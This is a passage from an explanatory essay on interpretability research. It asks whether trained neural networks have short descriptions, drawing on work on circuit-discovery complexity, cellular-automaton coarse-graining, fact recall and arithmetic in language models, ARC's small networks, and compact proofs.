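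A linear form may exist if any of these conditions fails. For example, x′ = x − x³ has one if the map may jump between the system's resting states. Liu, Ozay and Sontag also cite a system by Arathoon and Kvalheim with two resting states and a smooth linear form, which is possible because some of its trajectories don't stay bounded. The theorem doesn't exclude approximate linear forms. But if researchers fit a continuous map to data and require zero error, enough data at short enough intervals will rule out any map that keeps two of the final states apart.

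The system x′ = x − x³ still has a short description, and the coordinate w gives a quick way to compute its state at any time. For example, starting from 0.1, x reaches 0.998 at time 5. So a system can be easy to describe and predict without having a finite linear form.

This weakens the second step of hobs's argument, because a simple vector description doesn't have to make everything linear, as the addition networks show.

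### Short descriptions that are hard to find

A program may also have a short description that nobody can find in a reasonable time. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study this problem for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are deleted.

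Suppose we want to know whether a network of 100 neurons has a sufficient circuit of ten neurons for one particular input. We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten neurons from 100. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so it is as hard as a large family of search problems with no known efficient solution. In the worst case, all known methods take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks or small circuits, and the researchers also ruled out several kinds of approximate solution, given standard assumptions.

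Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is thought to be harder still, because even checking a candidate means searching for an input on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why simplified models can look faithful on familiar data but fail elsewhere, as Friedman and colleagues found. The connection seems weak, because Friedman and colleagues never searched for the smallest circuit, so their simplifications could have failed even if a better description were easy to find.

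One easier problem that can be solved efficiently is to find a sufficient circuit together with one neuron whose removal would break it. With 100 neurons, we could put them in any order and delete more and more of them from the front. The output is right when none are deleted, so if it is wrong when all are deleted, a single deletion somewhere in between must make it wrong. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a deletion in at most seven tests. The neurons that remain just before that deletion form a sufficient circuit, though it may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need.

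These are worst-case results for multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network used in the digit example, though transformers also contain them. Trained networks could have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

### Easier questions about the same system

The first step of hobs's argument assumes that a circuit has to simulate the system. Usually it only has to compute certain facts about the system, which can be much easier. For example, a Rule 30 pattern that starts from a single 1 grows by one cell at each end at every step, a fact that Condrey uses in the proof. We therefore know, without simulating anything, that the pattern is 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps.

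If a process has no shortcut, a network with a few dozen layers can't compute a million steps of it in a single pass. It has to approximate the result or solve an easier problem. Computational irreducibility is therefore a reason to doubt that the network simulates the system at all.

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for simple descriptions of how automata behave on a larger scale. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and used a fixed rule to translate each block into a single symbol. The translation succeeds if the symbols follow a coarse automaton of their own, meaning that running the original for N steps and then translating gives the same result as translating first and running the coarse automaton for one step.

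For example, Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, and it may be irreducible. A coarse version of it replaces each block of three cells with 1 if all three are 1, and with 0 otherwise. In Rule 146, three neighbouring 1s can only come from five 1s in a row at the previous step, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. So a block is all 1s after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s before. The coarse version is Rule 128, in which each stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends until it disappears. Rule 128 predicts what happens to large solid stretches of 1s in Rule 146 but leaves out all the smaller patterns.

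Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, though not all of them are informative. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule they consider proven irreducible, because it can imitate any computer. One of its coarse descriptions shows only that the pattern 01010 can't appear after the starting row. To show that a coarse description of an irreducible system can be more useful, they describe an automaton in which each cell has two independent parts, one following Rule 110 and the other Rule 128. The whole automaton is irreducible, but the part following Rule 128 is easy to predict.

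They found no coarse description for 16 rules, including Rule 30. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched all blocks of up to seven cells for translations into other elementary automata and still found none for the same 16. A 2015 study by Dzwinel and Magiera, cited in *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata*, suggests that only Rules 30 and 45 and their counterparts can't be simplified in this way. Nobody has proved that a larger block wouldn't work.

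Song and Grochow's search also shows that a problem can be much easier in practice than the number of possibilities suggests. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, ways to translate blocks of seven cells into 0s and 1s. Their method handled blocks of this size on a laptop by abandoning each partial translation as soon as it led to a contradiction. For blocks of four, it needed about 79 million comparisons, while brute force needed 16.7 billion. Similar shortcuts might help in a search for circuits, though the complexity results suggest that they won't work for every network.

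### Nonlinear updates of linear states

The second step of hobs's argument also conflates a system's states with the rule that updates them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found a simple layout of states in transformers trained on a task whose update rule is nonlinear.

Their training data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and print a symbol at each move. An ideal observer who knows the model but can't see its current state keeps a list of probabilities for the possible states, called a belief. After the symbol s, the belief η becomes

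η′ = ηT⁽ˢ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˢ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the table T⁽ˢ⁾ is the probability of printing s and moving from one given state to another. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of the numerator.

One simple model prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching partway through assigns probability 1/3 to each of the states "0 is next", "1 is next" and "the random bit is next". If the observer sees a 0, the numerator is (1/6, 1/3, 0), whose entries add up to 1/2, so the new belief is (1/3, 2/3, 0). If a 1 follows, the random bit must be next, and the belief becomes (0, 0, 1).

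The division makes the update nonlinear, but a change of coordinates can make it linear, as in Koopman's approach. If we leave out the division at each step, each new symbol multiplies the list by a fixed table, and one division at the end gives the correct belief.

For one model with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this model's output and fitted a linear map from the 64 coordinates of the transformer's final residual stream to the ideal beliefs. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane within the activations. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the fitted map sent every text to the centre, so the regression couldn't have produced the fractal by itself.

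Another model printed two random bits, followed by a 1 if exactly one of them was 1 and a 0 otherwise. There are 36 possible beliefs about this model's state, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next symbol, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). This layout was spread over several layers and was missing from the last one, perhaps because it was no longer useful there.

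So even an intricate set of states with a nonlinear update can have a simple vector layout. A rotation could align the fractal's plane with two of the 64 axes. But a linear readout only shows where the information is, not how the layers compute the update, which might be much harder to describe. The hidden systems were also very small. A belief about three states needs only two numbers, while one about a million states could need 999,999, unless the network keeps only a coarse version of it.

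## Trained networks that have resisted short explanations

Shai and colleagues knew the process behind their training data, so they knew what layout to look for. Researchers usually lack that advantage, so when they fail to explain a network, they can't tell from the failure alone whether it has no short description or they haven't found it. We know more when a network stores facts, because we know in advance that the facts follow no rule.

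### Facts with no rule behind them

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. They traced the lookup to five consecutive feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. These layers receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and a linear readout of their output gives the sport. When the team ran these layers separately from the rest of the model, the readout gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

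The lookup has to be nonlinear. A linear function f of the summed vectors would satisfy

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan).

If the two real players get high basketball scores, at least one of the invented ones must too. A single neuron can avoid this by computing ReLU(m + j − 1), where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and j is 1 if the surname is Jordan. Its output is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

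The evidence was against the team's first hypothesis, that many neurons do this independently, each recognising certain full names in one step and supplying everything the model knows about those people. Cutting the connections between the five layers made the model worse, so the layers build on one another's results. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan mostly differed from those that mattered for eight other facts about him. In neurons that directly affected the answer, typically only about 23% of the response to the specific combination of names arose in the neuron's own nonlinear step, so earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

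Under the second hypothesis, early layers scramble each full name into a vector nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, and later layers match these vectors to sports. Pure scrambling would make the sport unreadable in the early layers, but a linear classifier could already partly read it there, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for invented combinations of names, which pure scrambling can't explain. These results didn't rule out a weaker version, in which the early layers scramble the names but also store some knowledge. The team found this version very hard to test because so many results would be compatible with it.

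They did find one fairly readable neuron, which responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Setting it to its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". The team considered the attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly a failure.

In a later post, Google DeepMind's researchers argued that they should have expected this. They call a task pure memorisation if the examples seen so far don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. Knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's. Such a task has no general property, like an edge in an image, that a network could detect on the way to the answer. On a finite list of names, one can still describe any neuron exactly as a weighted list, such as

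3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

Describing a neuron by listing its responses only restates its outputs. A rotation replaces each list with a mixture of several lists, which is no easier to read. If the task has no useful intermediate properties, there are no better axes to find.

Recalling which sport an athlete plays is almost pure memorisation, though the surname alone gives some clue. The researchers compare such tasks to forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but exceptions like "children" have to be memorised. We can hope to find the rule in the network, but the exceptions are still a lookup table.

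The table is short, however. With the names already listed in order, recording one of three sports for each of 1,500 athletes takes at most 1,500 × log₂3, or about 2,400 bits, which is 300 bytes. A table of the network's own answers would take no more space and would match the network exactly on those names, including its mistakes. So the network's behaviour on this task has a short description, but nobody has a short account of how the weights produce it. The five layers contain roughly 250 million weights, although these also serve many other purposes.

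A short explanation may still exist, because a network can store facts in a simple way even when the facts themselves follow no rule. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, describe how to build a feed-forward layer that returns chosen facts, with no retraining. Their method explains how that layer works, but a trained network may store facts differently.

Researchers can test how well they understand a trained network by trying to match it without training. Another group tried this with random facts, each linking a pair of inputs to a label. They gave each label its own set of neurons, overlapping with those of other labels, and chose the input weights so that a label's neurons are all zero whenever that label is correct. The network then picks the label whose neurons are all zero. At 90% accuracy, the number of facts these hand-built networks could store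 grew almost as fast with size as it did for trained networks, but trained networks of the same size stored about 9.7 times as many. When the group set only the input weights by hand and trained the rest, the gap shrank to a factor of about 3.5. Trained networks evidently store facts more efficiently than this scheme does, and the group doesn't know how.

### Arithmetic in language models

Two studies describe language models' arithmetic quite differently, even though addition follows a rule and so might seem easier to explain.

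*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 30, for example, raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". The researchers classified it as responding both to a digit pattern in the result and to results between 4 and 6. This classification is approximate, because the ten numbers whose scores it raises most also include 948 and 324. No single such neuron can add, but several together can narrow down the answer. If one raises the scores of sums ending in 1 and another raises the scores of sums between 90 and 99, only 91 gets a higher score from both.

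*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as generalised helices and add them with the clock procedure from modular addition. Suppose a model places each number on one circle that repeats every 10 and another that repeats every 100. To add 27 and 64, it adds their angles:

- On the circle of 10, 252° + 144° = 396°, or 36° after a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 1.
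- On the circle of 100, 97.2° + 230.4° = 327.6°, which is the position of 91.

As in the modular-addition networks, the extra circle protects against small errors, since 90 and 91 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100 but 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10. The paper conjectures that models use the clock for accuracy, even though they could add numbers along a straight line. Preliminary results suggest that the language model GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it added along a line, because its linear representation of numbers is noisy.

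The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. Let s be the sum, and consider a neuron that computes

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9).

The cosine is 1 when s ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5. Someone who looked only at this neuron would call it a heuristic for a final digit, but might see a circle after looking at the whole layer. A helix read by many such neurons would fit both papers. But if the patterns vary irregularly from neuron to neuron, a complete account needs a long list of them, and the helix explains only how the model represents the numbers.

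Comparing how many answers each account predicts can't show which is right, because Llama-3.1-8B rarely gets a two-digit sum wrong. As with modular addition, "it adds correctly" already predicts nearly all of its answers. The errors are more useful, because a wrong angle on the circle of 100 should tend to make the answer wrong by a small amount or by a multiple of ten, whereas a missing heuristic should cause errors on the particular sums it covers. One could also change the angle on one circle and check whether the answer changes by the predicted amount.

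### Networks with a few hundred weights

Even very small networks can be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, all trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into another, with 432 weights, but have not fully explained it.

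Both of these networks read a list of numbers one at a time and then report the position of the second-largest. At each step, the vector of hidden neurons h changes to

h′ = ReLU(Wh + ux),

where x is the next number and W and u are learned weights. An output table then converts the final h into a score for each position.

For lists of two numbers, ARC wrote a perfect network by hand with only ten weights. After the network reads x₀ and x₁, its two hidden neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. So the network picks the smaller number, which is the second-largest of the two.

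A trained network of the same size comes close to this. Its two scores differ by a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the network is always right as long as a particular one of the coefficients is larger. In the other two, the coefficients would have to be equal for it to always be right, and they match to about one part in 2,048. The mismatch produces wrong answers in two thin wedges, which together contain about one pair in 13,000 (2π × 2,048). That is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network.

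This calculation is also an explanation in ARC's sense, meaning an estimate of a network's performance from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC judges such estimates by two tests. An estimate passes the more practical test if it is at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. The stricter test counts surprises in bits. Finding that a weight is positive, when it could equally well have been negative, counts as one bit. For the ten-weight network, 14 checks of signs and sizes add 14 bits, four comparisons of coefficients add 4, and the two close matches add 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network. ARC finds it plausible that the ten-weight network meets this standard, because training probably had to make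 the closely matched coefficients nearly equal.

Checking every region becomes impractical in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-weight network, which handles lists of three, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate roughly matched random sampling.

The 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons, handles lists of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that is nearly separate from the rest. Neuron 2 adds its own previous value to neuron 4's. Neuron 4 subtracts both previous values from the new input and applies the ReLU. The table shows the values of both neurons at each step of a short list.

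| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Their sum is the largest number so far, and neuron 4's value is how much the latest input raised it. Three more neurons use these values to compute maxima, two of which leave out one recent input. Such maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest. ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten of these maxima with 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time.

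The analysis didn't get much further. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network. Rounding weights such as 0.97 to 1 also introduces small errors that add up. The hand-built network shows that a fairly simple method can solve the task, but not that the trained network uses it.

ARC has challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does. That is a demanding standard because running the network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy with a typical error of √(0.953 × 0.047/10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points.

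One reader found a formula for four of the neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. It explained 99.2% of the variation in what those neurons receive from the previous step. Another reader found that setting all inputs except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100%, so the smaller numbers interfere with the calculation. Both described their accounts as incomplete. ARC asked the second reader to deduce the patterns from the weights instead of observing them, and to use them to estimate accuracy.

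No complete explanation seems to have followed. Hilton (2026), who leads research at ARC, still described the models as uninterpreted in the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August 2026.

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes estimates that significantly outperform sampling for wide networks with random weights. The method carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers. For example, if a neuron's sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average ReLU output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running any inputs. In a trained network, the weights depend on one another in ways that such averages miss. One of ARC's ideas is to find a structured distribution that could plausibly have produced the trained weights, which would also be a way to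 compress them.

The 432 weights take up 1,728 bytes at ordinary precision, and a computer can run the network in a tiny fraction of a second, so the network is already a short, fast program. It is still hard to explain because ARC lacks a shortcut that covers all inputs at once.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can also measure how much an explanation leaves out by trying to prove something with it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes one such method, compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced. Researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and uses the explanation to calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter calculation, or both.

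Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63, for example, can form 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, for instance by showing that the network always gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the one it attends to most.

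The difficulty is that trained weights only approximately follow such a pattern. Suppose two tables in a row have the form A + E and B + F, where A and B are the parts we understand and E and F are irregular remainders. Their product is

(A + E)(B + F) = AB + AF + EB + EF.

Only the first term is fully explained. Calculating the other three exactly takes many steps, so a short proof uses an upper limit on their size and assumes that they always favour the wrong answer. Suppose AB gives the right answer a lead of 3 points, and the remainders contribute 100 terms of size 0.1 with irregular signs. These typically add up to about 0.1 × √100 = 1, so the network is almost always right. But terms of this size could add up to 10 if their signs all matched, so a proof based only on their sizes can't guarantee the right answer.

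Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and consider it a key obstacle. Because of it, a proof that skips over the remainders is shorter but gives a weaker guarantee. They also could not shorten much of the part of the proof that deals with the output-value weights, which determine what the network copies once attention has selected a position. Yip and colleagues found a similar problem in modular addition, where the error bounds they could prove were far above the actual errors.

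A weak guarantee can therefore arise because the explanation is missing part of the algorithm, or because the remainders are noise that hardly affects the answers. If replacing the remainders with random numbers of the same size left accuracy unchanged, they were probably noise. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases, which is close to what ARC's estimates try to provide.

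### Whether short accounts exist

Some writers think results like these reflect the nature of the systems. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of work have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and blame a flawed foundational assumption in the field. Wolfram, in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, connects machine learning and biological evolution to computational irreducibility. The two processes are similar in at least one respect, since both keep what works whether or not anyone could understand it.

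*The limited upside of interpretability* applies irreducibility to future AI systems that act in the world. It argues that running such a system in the same environment is generally the most efficient way to predict it, so studying its internals is unlikely to give reliable predictions. Coarse models might still work in unfamiliar situations, but only for limited predictions.

Researchers who expect better methods to succeed can reply that irreducibility, in Wolfram's sense, concerns exact results. Easier questions, such as how wide a Rule 30 pattern is, can still have quick answers. ARC wants to predict only how often a network is right, which may be possible without a shortcut to each answer. These researchers can also point to explanations that already work, such as those of networks that do modular addition. Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*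 that the number of success stories is rising fast.

*Returning to ARC*, written by ARC's executive director in 2026, makes the most ambitious optimistic case, which rests on two claims. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of a table, people may be surprised at first, but in essentially every such case they have eventually understood why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a version of this belief the "no coincidence principle". The second claim is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, so if gradient descent can find a network, a similar search might find its explanation. The director considers the first claim very likely and the second less likely than not.

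Sceptics could answer that the history of mathematics is a biased sample, because people tend to study problems they have some hope of solving and to remember the ones they solved. A good explanation also needn't be short. If a model has memorised a million unrelated facts, an explanation of its accuracy on them may have to cover each fact separately. An explanation found by gradient descent could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC accepts something like this, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. The approach could therefore succeed even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right to doubt that people will be able to read the explanations it produces.

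### What a failed search can show

A failed search can rule out particular explanations, but not every short one. Google DeepMind's team had good evidence against one-step recognition of names because its predictions turned out to be false. But the embedding table of the modular-addition network also looked irregular until researchers wrote it in the Fourier basis.

We can sometimes know that a network's behaviour has no short description, but only from knowing how the data was made. If a researcher assigns one of 16 labels at random to each of 10,000 inputs, the labels contain 40,000 bits, and by the counting argument almost no such list can be shortened noticeably. A network that reproduces all the labels can't have a much shorter description either. This reasoning doesn't apply to a network that finds the second-largest number, since a few lines of code specify that task completely.

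A failed search for a short explanation would be stronger evidence if researchers knew how often their method finds one that exists. They could build networks with a known short algorithm, such as ARC's hand-built network with 22 neurons, then disguise them by reordering and rescaling the neurons and adding small random errors to the weights. If a method regularly recovered the algorithm from these networks but failed on trained ones of the same size, that would suggest the trained networks work differently. If it failed on both, researchers would learn little about the trained networks.
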